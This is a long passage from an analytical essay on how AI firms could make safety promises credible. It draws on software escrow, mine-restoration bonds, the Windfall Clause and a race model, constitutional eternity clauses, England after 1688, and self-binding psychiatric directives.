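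The developer deposits the code with a specialist escrow company, with instructions for turning it into a working program, and updates the deposit when it releases new versions. For an extra fee, the escrow company can test whether the deposit is complete. The contract lists the events that trigger release, typically the developer's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the software. If the hospital believes one of these events has happened, it notifies the escrow company, which tells the developer. If the developer does not object within a set time, often a couple of weeks, the escrow company releases the code. If the developer objects, the escrow company usually waits for an arbitrator or a court to decide. Once the code is released, the hospital may use it only to maintain its own software.

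The escrow company does not have to judge who is right. That works well when the trigger is a bankruptcy, which is a public event, but it would not work if the trigger were "the firm acted irresponsibly". An AI firm's contract would need a trigger such as a missed publication date or an auditor's written finding. It would also have to name someone who could demand release, as the hospital can, because members of the public are not parties to the contract and normally could not. A dispute can also take months, and a dangerous model might already be in use by then.

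### What could an AI firm deposit?

Money is the simplest deposit, because everyone agrees on its value and an arbitrator can order the return of part of it.

Shares have an advantage over money because the penalty grows with the temptation. If breaking the promise makes the company more valuable, the shares it forfeits become more valuable too. But the loss falls on all the stockholders, and managers who own little stock may hardly feel it. The shares also have to leave the firm's control. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes put the stake at about $74 billion in late November, roughly nine times the $8 billion bond. The fund may do a great deal of good through donations, but it does not serve as such a pledge, because Anthropic wholly owns it and the announcement does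 not make the shares forfeit if the company breaks a safety promise.

Patents and trade secrets make poor hostages because competitors want them. Model weights have the same problem. More seriously, if an escrow company published a firm's weights because the firm had neglected safety, the penalty could harm the people the promise was meant to protect. Depositing a copy also would not deprive the firm of the model. Source-code escrow works with copies because it is meant to help the customer, but a hostage has to be something the firm would miss. A firm could instead promise to withdraw a model from sale for a time, but someone would have to be able to enforce the withdrawal.

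Access to computing power may be the most promising option. A firm that rents its computers could authorise the supplier to cut back the service if an arbitrator found a breach. The loss would begin at once, and the supplier could restore the service if the finding proved wrong. However, a supplier would lose revenue by enforcing the penalty, and it may have other reasons to hesitate. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and own shares in it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They also sell their own AI models, so outsiders might doubt their motives if they did cut Anthropic off.

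### Bonds for restoring mines

American coal mining uses bonds on a large scale. Under a 1977 federal law, a company generally has to post a bond before it can get a permit for a surface mine. The bond must cover the regulator's cost of restoring the land if the company doesn't. The regulator can return up to 60 percent once the company has refilled and regraded the land, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest for a further period, normally at least five years, or ten in dry regions. Inspectors can see whether the company has done the work.

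The law also allowed self-bonding, in which a financially strong company could give its own promise to pay instead of a deposit or an insurer's guarantee. Between August 2015 and April 2016, three of the largest coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy with more than $2 billion in self-bonds between them. In Wyoming, Alpha had self-bonds of $411 million, and the state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million during the bankruptcy. Regulators had little leverage, because closing the mines would have cut off the income that was supposed to pay for restoring them. The companies reorganised, and other guarantees largely replaced the self-bonds. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

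A self-bond is a company's own promise to pay if it fails to meet an obligation. If a company can't afford to restore its land, it probably can't afford to pay its self-bond either. An AI firm might instead break its word because it is about to become very rich, in which case it could easily pay. But a struggling laboratory may also cut corners to survive, and its self-bond would then be worthless. Money set aside in advance or an insurer's guarantee would cover both cases.

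### The rule against penalties

Coal bonds rest on a statute, but a private bond is subject to an old rule of contract law, under which courts in England and the United States refuse to enforce a term that merely punishes a breach. American courts generally allow a contract to fix damages in advance if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss. English courts ask whether the burden on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party." *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's online analysis, applies this English test to AI firms. If a court strikes out the term, the innocent party can claim only ordinary damages.

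The rule fits badly with the bond calculation because G/p depends on the firm's gain from a breach and how easily it could get away with one, while a court looks at the other party's loss or interest. If a firm pledges $8 billion to a charity that would lose nothing from the breach, the sum looks like a penalty, even if the danger to the public is enormous.

Lawyers have some ways around this. The firm could make the contract with a body whose purpose is to protect the public, since that body would have a stronger interest in performance. The contract could also charge the firm $8 billion for releasing an untested model without calling the release a breach. English courts apply the penalty rule only to payments for a breach, although they look at the substance of a term as well as its wording. But the firm would then have permission to release the model if it paid. A safer approach is to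 keep the bond modest and improve detection. If p were 0.8, a bond of just over $2.5 billion would deter a $2 billion gain, leaving aside wrongful forfeiture.

### Promising away the windfall

Another approach is to reduce G, so that the firm has less to gain from breaking its word or racing ahead. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit to donating part of any extremely large profits, and that they make that commitment before any of them has a serious chance of earning them. The donation would work like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy.

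| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion under the clause. If the firm had only a 1 percent chance of such profits when it signed, and discounted the future at 10 percent a year, the expected cost of the whole commitment at signing would have been about $649 million. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law would allow directors to sign such a clause, since courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then and later brought him more than $5 billion. But the low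 probability reduces only the expected cost at signing, and a firm that did become that rich would then owe the full amount.

The clause could also make AI development safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to a model of a race in which each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, but extra safety slows a firm down. A number e measures how bad it is for a firm if a rival wins, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the firms know one another's abilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

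Now suppose the winner has to donate a fraction τ of the prize to causes that the firms rate at d on the same scale. The race then works as if e had fallen to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 without the clause, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the winner has to donate half the prize and d is 0.2, the effective e falls to about 0.44 and safety rises to 0.45. The leader gives up money but is more likely to survive and keep the rest. On a scale where a safe win without donations is worth 1, its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, and the runner-up's rises from 0.05 to about 0.23. These numbers only illustrate the formula, but they show why competitors might want to bind one another.

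The result depends on firms believing that the winner will pay. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw from the clause once they learn who is ahead, but those firms are still racing. A firm that has already won must pay and gets little from the clause in return. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a firm might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone probably cannot stop a firm determined to ignore it.

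English courts might not do much to enforce a pledge. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* considers a firm that has agreed to pay 10 percent of its windfall profits. On profits of $1 trillion, it pays $100 billion if it keeps its word. If it refuses and has a 40 percent chance of losing in court, it expects to pay $40 billion plus legal fees, so it refuses. If the firm broke the agreement before the profits arrived, a judge might dismiss them as speculation and award little. The firm could also sell its technology to an innocent buyer, and a court would not order it to break that sale.

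The analysis suggests basing the clause on shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. The firm could go further and issue the shares when it makes the promise, so the recipient already owns them when the profits arrive. The firm might still try to move its technology to another company.

Competition law is another difficulty. The same law student's *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if many firms adopted the agreements and publicised them well, regulators might treat this as an unlawful arrangement between competitors, which would make the agreements void. It considers this unlikely but still advises firms not to advertise that they have signed or urge others to join. However, the commitment is supposed to influence competitors, so they have to know about it. No leading AI firm appears to have signed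 a Windfall Clause, and OpenAI has dropped its own early cap on investors' profits.

### The founders' 80 percent

A personal pledge by Anthropic's seven founders could also reduce the temptation. Fortune (2026) reported in January that they were pledging to donate 80 percent of their wealth. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the pledge as a response to extreme inequality, not as a safety measure. The company's share-offering documents in October described the pledge as 80 percent of the founders' equity in Anthropic. That was worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share.

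Nobody can enforce the founders' pledges. Canelakes reports that the documents describe them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, the timing or the recipients. A charity can sometimes sue over a promised gift, but these founders have not promised a gift to any particular charity.

Even if the founders keep their word, the effect on their incentives may be modest. They would still own shares worth about $28 billion at the offering price, or $4 billion each on average. A higher share price may also appeal to them because it would let them give more to causes they care about. In the race model, this is the case of a donation that a firm values, rather than one that it regards as money lost.

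The founders could make the pledge binding by irrevocably giving the shares to a charity they do not control, although restrictions on their shares could last up to a year after the offering. They would lose little power by doing so, because together they control 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote through a special share. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), each founder can give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still help decide how to cast that vote.

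## How do constitutions protect a clause from later majorities?

Anthropic's founders can withdraw their pledge whenever they like. Constitution writers guard against this kind of reversal with entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Entrenchment works without a bond or hostage, by requiring anyone who wants to remove the rule to win a vote, or a series of votes, that an ordinary law would not need.

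### Supermajorities, delays and vetoes

The weakest common technique is to require a supermajority. If a chamber of 300 members needs a two-thirds vote to change a clause, 101 members can protect it, but only for as long as that many want to. Brazil's constitution requires three-fifths of legislators to approve an amendment in two consecutive votes. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) considers this only slightly stricter than the simple majority that passes ordinary laws. In the 1990s, a sitting Brazilian president still got the ban on his own re-election lifted. An electoral system can also turn a modest lead into a supermajority. In Hungary's 2010 election, the Fidesz alliance won more than two-thirds of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote, and it replaced the constitution the following year.

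Some constitutions delay amendments so that a change needs lasting support. The French constitution of 1791 required three successive legislatures to approve a change before a special assembly could make it. The monarchy that the constitution had established fell within a year, so nobody used the procedure. Greece requires two parliamentary votes with a general election between them. The election slows the process and was meant to let voters judge the proposal. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) argues that this does not happen in practice, because Greeks choose a party for its general programme and amendments hardly feature in the campaign.

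A clause is usually safer when several bodies must consent to changing it. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. In Canada, the number of provinces that must agree depends on the subject, and a few changes need all ten. Suppose three bodies each have an even chance of approving a change. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is one in eight. If one party controls all three and they decide together, the chance is one in two. A company that requires the consent of its board, its founders and a trust gets little extra protection if the same few people control all three.

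Most countries combine these techniques. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, Tsebelis compared the amendment rules of 103 democracies. Of the countries where only one body has to approve an amendment, 89 percent require at least a two-thirds majority. The figure drops to 63 percent where two bodies have to approve and to 52 percent where three do. Bulgaria and Mongolia require a three-quarters vote in a single chamber, while Australia, Denmark and Ireland require only simple majorities from three bodies.

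An eternity clause is stronger still on paper, because it declares part of the constitution unamendable by any majority. These clauses have become common. According to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017), unamendable provisions appeared in 17 percent of the world's constitutions written between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those written between 1945 and 1988, and 53 percent of those written between 1989 and 2013.

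### Germany's eternity clause

The best-known eternity clause is Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, the constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949. It bars any amendment that affects the division of the country into states (*Länder*), the principle that the states take part in making federal laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, commits Germany to human rights and binds every branch of government to the basic rights. Article 20 defines the country as a democratic and social federal state, in which public authority comes from the people and the government must obey the law.

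The drafters were thinking of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars. Its constitution had no eternity clause. The parliament could change anything in it by a two-thirds vote with two-thirds of the members present, and it often passed laws that departed from the constitution without altering its text. In March 1933 the Nazis used this procedure to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws on its own, even unconstitutional ones. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, after the government had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies and while Nazi paramilitaries stood in the building.

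An eternity clause like the one in Germany's Basic Law would probably not have stopped the Nazis, but it would have denied them the appearance of legality, which mattered to the judges and civil servants who kept working for the regime. The Basic Law also requires every amendment to change the text expressly, so nobody can suspend a principle without admitting it.

Article 79(3) leaves most individual basic rights open to amendment. These rights, such as freedom of expression and the right to property, are in Articles 2 to 19, which it does not list. Parliament can amend them with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, provided that it respects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. The Federal Constitutional Court has also read the clause narrowly. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without ordinary review by the courts, although three of the eight judges dissented.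 A narrow reading gives elected governments more freedom to amend the constitution, but it also means that courts can weaken principles that were meant to be permanent.

### Removing the lock first

Many eternity clauses forbid changes to a principle but not to the clause itself, so opponents can first repeal the clause and then change the principle. Portugal's 1976 constitution listed collective ownership of the means of production among its unamendable principles. In 1989 Portugal removed that principle from the list, and Roznai notes that nobody asked the court to review the change.

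The same method works against supermajority requirements. Hungary's old constitution required four-fifths of parliament to approve the rules for preparing a new one. Fidesz had the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution but not four-fifths, so in 2010 it passed an amendment deleting the four-fifths requirement.

Lawyers have three views of this loophole, according to Roznai. Some accept it as long as the two steps happen in order. Others see no point in requiring separate steps and would allow both changes in a single act. Roznai rejects both views and argues that courts should treat every eternity clause as protecting itself, even without explicit wording, because otherwise the clause would mean almost nothing. German lawyers mostly read Article 79(3) this way. A clearer solution, which Roznai also recommends, is to write the protection into the clause. He adds that even a removable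 clause has some value, since removing it takes an extra public debate and politicians may hesitate to repeal a clause described as permanent in their constitution.

A clause's protection also depends on whether it was in the original constitution or added later by amendment. In 1861 Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery, but the states never ratified it. Roznai argues that the ban would not have been permanent anyway, because one use of the amending power cannot bind later uses. In his theory, only the people who make a constitution can limit those who amend it, just as the person who sets up a trust can limit the trustees. The people could also replace the whole constitution. Germany's Basic Law provides that it will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new one. Whether the first generation has a right to bind later ones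 in this way is a separate question.

### What courts can add and take away

A court usually decides whether an amendment violates an eternity clause. India's Supreme Court went further and created unamendable principles that the constitution's text does not contain. India's parliament can amend most provisions with two-thirds of the members voting in each house, if they are also a majority of all members. By the early 1970s Indira Gandhi's government had such a majority and was using it to override court rulings that protected property. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged the state's land reforms and the amendments that supported them.

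In April 1973 the court ruled by seven to six that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its "basic structure". The judges in the majority listed different features of this structure, including democracy, the separation of powers and the supremacy of the constitution. The court still upheld most of the challenged amendments. Its reasoning resembles Roznai's comparison with a trust. A body that gets its authority from the constitution may alter the constitution but may not replace it.

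The government responded within days by passing over three judges from the majority and appointing a dissenter as chief justice. In 1975, during a state of emergency, parliament passed an amendment that barred courts from hearing disputes over Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment but upheld her election. Parliament then passed another amendment, which barred courts from reviewing amendments, and the court struck this down in 1980. The doctrine has lasted more than fifty years, but it began with a majority of one, and a government with more success in choosing judges might have ended it early.

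Honduras's 1982 constitution was more carefully drafted, but the result was worse. It barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again. A separate article made both the ban and itself unamendable, so a later majority could not legally repeal the protection first and then the ban. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he tried to hold a poll on rewriting the constitution. His opponents called the poll an attempt to stay in power.

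In December 2012 the Honduran congress dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of the congress, became president of the country in 2014. In 2015 the reconstituted chamber ruled that the constitutional ban on presidential re-election could not be applied because it violated political rights and freedom of expression. Hernández ran again in 2017 and won a disputed election.

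The Honduran judges removed the clause without an amendment by refusing to apply it, and no higher court could overrule them. Eternity clauses move power from legislatures to whoever interprets the clause, so people who want to get around one have a reason to gain control of the interpreter. A company creates the same incentive when it gives a trust or panel final authority to interpret its founding promise.

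### Do rigid constitutions last?

Elkins and colleagues compiled a history of the constitutions of every independent state except Britain from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792 new constitutional systems, of which 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They considered a system to have ended when a country suspended its constitution or replaced it without following the old amendment procedure.

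The average constitution lasted 17 years, but the average was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. About 7 percent lasted less than two years, and only an estimated 19 percent would last 50 years. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844.

Elkins and colleagues tested whether constitutions that are easier to amend last longer. They estimated how much each type of amendment procedure raises or lowers the chance of an amendment in a given year, then used these estimates to score how easy each constitution was to amend. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder.

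Their explanation is that a leader who finds the constitution in the way will change one rule and keep the rest if amending it is easy enough, but may throw out the whole document if amending it is too hard. Getúlio Vargas did the latter in Brazil in 1937, when the constitution would have prevented his re-election. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reported that Ginsburg and Melton credited flexibility for the Norwegian constitution's survival to 200 years. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100. Norway's is flexible only in relative terms, since an amendment has to wait for an election and then win two-thirds of parliament.

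The US Constitution is an exception to this pattern because it is hard to amend yet has lasted since 1789. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who quit smoking at 117, started again a year later and lived to 122.

The evidence has since weakened. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* notes that other scholars severely criticised the statistical methods, and two of the three original researchers later changed their minds about amendment rules. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's "amendment culture", its general willingness to amend, predicts constitutional change better than its formal rules do. In their analysis of 790 constitutions, the formal rules had no statistically significant effect. This undermines the comparison between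 70 and 13 percent, because the scores for ease of amendment depended on estimates of how much those rules matter.

Tsebelis disagrees with Ginsburg and Melton. He looks only at democracies, measures rigidity by combining the number of bodies that must approve an amendment with the size of the majorities required, and gives more weight to important amendments. With this approach, he finds that countries with rigid rules have few or minor amendments. Countries with flexible rules vary widely, because people may not want to amend a constitution even when they can. Scholars also disagree about which constitutions are rigid. Tsebelis's index has a correlation of only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's across the 66 countries both cover.

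Even if the 2007 result is right, it applies to whole constitutions, not individual clauses. The constitutions that let presidents abolish their own term limits count as survivors, although the term limits are gone. Someone who wants to protect one promise could reasonably prefer a rigid clause inside a flexible document. Leaders can then change everything else without overthrowing the whole document, so the promise is less likely to be lost with it. An AI firm's charter could use this design, with ordinary rules for most matters and special protection for a few commitments.

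### Why would anyone in power obey?

A prime minister backed by an army could ignore all of these rules. Elster quotes the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who compared a king bound by fundamental laws to Ulysses at the mast. In Spinoza's view, ministers who refuse an order that violates those laws are obeying the king's earlier and more considered command. This argument describes what the ministers should do, but does not explain why they would risk their positions to do it.

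Elkins and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Barry Weingast and others, argue that the people living under a constitution have to enforce it themselves, because no outside power enforces it as a court enforces a contract. Each person is better off if everyone resists a violation together, but worst off resisting alone.

Suppose a government violates the constitution in a way that lowers the payoff of each of two groups by 3. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1, and the government backs down only if both groups resist. In the table, the first number in each pair is the first group's payoff.

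| | Second group resists | Second group gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **First group resists** | −1, −1 | −4, −3 |
| **First group gives in** | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |

Each group resists if it expects the other to resist and gives in if it expects the other to give in. The violation fails if both resist. Suppose the first group thinks the second will resist with probability q. Resisting then gives the first group −q − 4(1 − q), or 3q − 4, which is better than the −3 it gets from giving in only if q is above one-third.

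A written constitution can raise q. If the text limits a president to one term, everyone can see when the president breaks the limit, and each group can expect that the others have noticed too. Mexico's one-term limit for presidents has held since 1917, and Elkins and colleagues credit the public's great respect for the constitution. They also found that constitutions last longer if the public ratified them, though only in democracies and not in autocracies, which fits this account. A vague clause is much less useful, because one group may see a violation where another sees a reasonable interpretation.

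The government can also break up the coalition. If it compensates the second group so that the group loses only 0.5 from the violation, the group will not resist, because it would lose 1 by resisting. The first group is then alone and gives in. An AI firm could do the same with employees who own shares, if breaking a safety promise would make those shares much more valuable.

### England after 1688

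The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast published the standard historical example of a self-enforcing constraint in 1989. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), a political economist's essay on AI companies, recounts that English kings before 1688 often manipulated or broke the terms of their loans, which made lenders wary and credit expensive. In 1672, for example, Charles II suspended repayments on more than £1 million of debt. A king could promise to behave better, but nobody could force him to keep that promise.

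In the revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters helped William of Orange replace James II. Afterward, the Crown could no longer raise taxes or change loan terms without Parliament's consent. It needed money from Parliament regularly, especially for war, and James's removal had shown that a king who overreached could lose the throne. Many members of Parliament had money to lend or friends who lent it, so they had their own reasons to make sure the government paid its debts. North and Weingast also argued that Parliament could not become the new tyrant, because the Crown kept some power and the courts became more independent. They pointed out that government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and that the interest rate on its long-term borrowing fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent by 1739.

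Historians and economists have challenged most parts of this account. Gregory Clark found no sign in returns on land and other private capital that investors felt safer after 1688, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades, and that wars explained much of the movement. If the new institutions made the government's promise credible, they took a long time to lower those costs. Other historians give more credit to taxes, especially the excise, which dates from the civil war of the 1640s. On this view, lenders may have trusted the government because it had more revenue rather than because its power was limited.

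David Stasavage's objection is the most useful one for companies. He found that lenders' confidence depended on which party was in control. The Whigs had close ties to government creditors, while the Tories drew more support from landowners, who paid heavy taxes to service the debt. Borrowing tended to cost more when the Tories were strong, even though Parliament had the same formal powers. Steven Pincus and James Robinson also accept that 1688 mattered, but attribute its effects more to the shift in political power than to new legal rules.

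These objections seriously weaken the claim that one settlement quickly made England creditworthy, but they do less to weaken the idea that a constraint lasts when some party is able and willing to defend it. Stasavage's evidence makes that idea more precise, because a body with the power to enforce a promise may stop doing so when different people take control of it.

### From constitutions to company charters

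Companies can use equivalents of most of these techniques. A charter can require a supermajority vote of stockholders before a clause is changed, or the separate consent of holders of a special class of shares. It can also require notice or a second vote. It is less clear how far the law lets a company make a clause permanent.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* criticises the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces this document and can rewrite it at any time, so the essay compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose tolerant policies depended on his own character. As a first step, the essay suggests an outside board of five to seven members that could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review. Anthropic would have to give the board its powers through a contract that the company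 could not change alone. A corporate charter is already better protected than Claude's constitution, because management normally cannot amend it alone and a court will enforce it.

But a company has no constitutional court of its own. Delaware judges decide disputes over a Delaware company's charter under the state's company law, and only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. There is no basic structure doctrine for companies, so a judge who finds that the right people approved an amendment by the right procedure will not normally ask whether it destroyed the founders' purpose. A firm cannot dismiss the state's judges, which makes it harder to do what the Honduran congress did, but it may be able to replace the members of a trust or panel that it set up itself.

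A company can also escape a protected clause in ways that countries rarely use. It can merge into a company whose charter lacks the clause, or sell its business and dissolve. It can also move its legal home to another state, as Tesla did in 2024 when it left Delaware for Texas. These are the corporate version of the two-step loophole, because the owners get rid of the clause without amending it. Replacing a country's constitution outside its amendment rules often takes a crisis or a coup, while companies merge and move routinely. A careful drafter would therefore require the same special consent for a merger, move, major sale or dissolution as for an amendment.

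A company's equivalent of Parliament is harder to find. Parliament could refuse to fund the Crown, and many of its members or their friends would have lost money if the Crown defaulted. An AI firm's investors and suppliers of computing power have similar leverage, but they often stand to gain if the firm drops a costly promise. The public would lose, but it has no vote on the firm's budget. A trust that can elect directors has some power even without money, if its trustees are willing to use that power and the firm cannot take it away.

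Financial leverage can also run out. Charles I governed for eleven years without calling a Parliament and had to summon one in 1640 only because he could not pay for a war with the Scots. An AI firm that can pay for its computers and staff out of revenue does not need to go back to anyone for money.

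## By what right does an earlier decision bind a later one?

A trust or a charter clause may be able to hold a firm to its founders' promise, but that does not show that the founders had any right to bind their successors. Most of the debate about this right concerns constitutions, through which dead people seem to govern living ones. But the problem arises even when a single person makes a promise that binds them later.

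### Patients who bind themselves

Some psychiatric patients make fairly literal Ulysses contracts. A person with bipolar disorder, who is usually well between episodes of mania or depression, may know from experience that she refuses treatment when she is manic and regrets it afterwards. While she is well, she can write a self-binding directive, which tells clinicians to treat her in a future episode even if she objects. She can draft an ordinary advance directive alone, but a member of her treatment team also signs a self-binding one. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

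Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. The main benefit is early treatment. Clinicians normally have to wait until a patient becomes dangerous, and one patient said this never happens in their episodes, so the hospital could not step in without a directive. A psychologist described another patient who could spend twice as long in hospital if her medication started late. The interviewees had chosen a directive or worked with one, so they were likely to approve of it. Few Dutch patients have a directive, partly because clinicians must complete a long and complicated legal procedure before they can act on one. The procedure protects patients from abuse, but it delays the treatment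 that the directive was supposed to speed up.

England and Wales have been more cautious. The Mental Health Act 2025 lets a patient write an advance choice document, but under the part of the Act titled *Help and information for patients*, it applies only when she lacks the capacity to decide for herself. Even then, clinicians must consider it but need not follow it, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026).

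Many patients want something stronger, a self-binding directive. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to 20,134 people in 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder in the study, 77 percent thought such directives were a good idea. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82 percent were in favour, and almost nine in ten of these supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain her or him if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

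Only 65 of the 565 rejected the idea, but 26 of them objected that their thinking during an episode is valid too, which is hard to dismiss. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and thought depression was far more destructive, but did not expect to convince a psychiatrist of this.

We cannot infer from the survey what share of all patients would agree with either side, because only about 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed it and the question opened with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one. Still, many supporters knew what compulsory treatment was like. More than a third had been through it, compared with a quarter of the opponents.

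### When the later refusal is competent

Most of the patients in the survey seemed to assume that clinicians would overrule them only after they had lost the ability to decide. But a directive works best at the start of an episode, when the patient may still be able to decide. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, people who propose these contracts usually mean them to apply while the patient is most likely still legally competent.

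The philosopher Dan Brock saw no good reason to let an earlier self overrule a later one whose judgement is sound. He called this kind of binding a "tyranny of the present", as *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* recounts. Living by your own idea of a good life includes being able to revise it.

Experience can also make the later judgement better. *Consent in flux* discusses people who join a brain implant trial and agree in advance to have the device removed. Some may come to depend on it and want to keep it. The article argues that the earlier agreement should not automatically override this later wish, because they now know what living with the implant is like and could not have known this when they signed.

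A binding promise can also be justified because it protects other people. Some authors have proposed Ulysses contracts for patients who receive animal organs, under which they could not withdraw their consent to infection controls. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* objects, correctly, that these patients differ from Ulysses because they expect no period of impaired judgement. But if the controls are justified, it is because an infection could spread to others, and that remains true even if the patient's later refusal is rational. An AI firm's safety promise is closer to this case than to the bipolar patient's, because most of the people it protects are outside the firm.

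### Which self should others help?

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) asked how bystanders should choose between a person's earlier and later wishes. He began with a film of *Moby Dick*, in which Captain Ahab has just lost a leg to the whale. Three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith closes the wound with a hot iron. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them not to do it, but nobody in the audience thinks they should have let him go.

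Schelling first thought this was an easy case because the man would have thanked the sailors afterwards, but then he began to doubt that the thanks prove anything. A man who has recovered no longer feels the pain, and a man who has not yet been burned cannot fully imagine it. Schelling noticed the same bias in his own writing about people who won't get out of bed. He writes only when he is awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented." Company founders have this bias too, because they usually write the charter before the firm has much revenue, without the directors who will later have to turn revenue down.

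Thomas Schelling tentatively concluded that nobody can calculate whether Ahab's life is worth the pain, and that people instead side with one of his two selves. Both selves may be authentic, in which case the problem is how to treat them fairly, and it is a mistake to look for the "real" one. Bystanders also have interests of their own. If a man terrorises his family when drunk, they can help his sober self keep him from drinking without settling which self is the true one. Similarly, people whom a dangerous model could harm have reason to side with a firm's earlier promise, whatever the firm's true character.

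The law mostly refuses to side with a person's earlier decision against his later one. Schelling wrote that in the United States a man can pay a weight-loss resort to keep him until he is thin, but the resort must let him leave when he asks. The army can make a recruit stay because it is a second party with its own interest in the agreement. A promise to oneself is only a vow, which the law does not enforce. Schelling saw some need for enforceable vows, but he worried that the wrong self might act first. If vows were enforceable, Mr Hyde could legally oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. A founder who wants to stay in charge can likewise entrench his own power and describe it as protecting the mission.

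### The Russian nobleman

A case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the later self look even more like another person. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes it in full. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to consent, and she refuses.

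Parfit approved of her refusal. He held that a person's identity over time consists of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be strong or weak. When they become weak enough, it makes sense to speak of a new self. The wife made her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged man can no more release her from it than a stranger could.

Beck replies that this proves too much. Parfit also held that nobody can bind another person by making a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different person, the young man was giving away someone else's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her own promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that the husband has lost his ideals but kept some of his memories and plans, so he may still have some right to release her.

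A board of directors can change much more completely than the nobleman did. The law avoids Beck's puzzle by treating the company as the same legal person throughout its existence, which is why it still owes its old debts after the people who borrowed the money have left. The point about the wife is harder to avoid, because any trustees the founders ask to guard a promise will also change their minds or be replaced by people who never gave their word.

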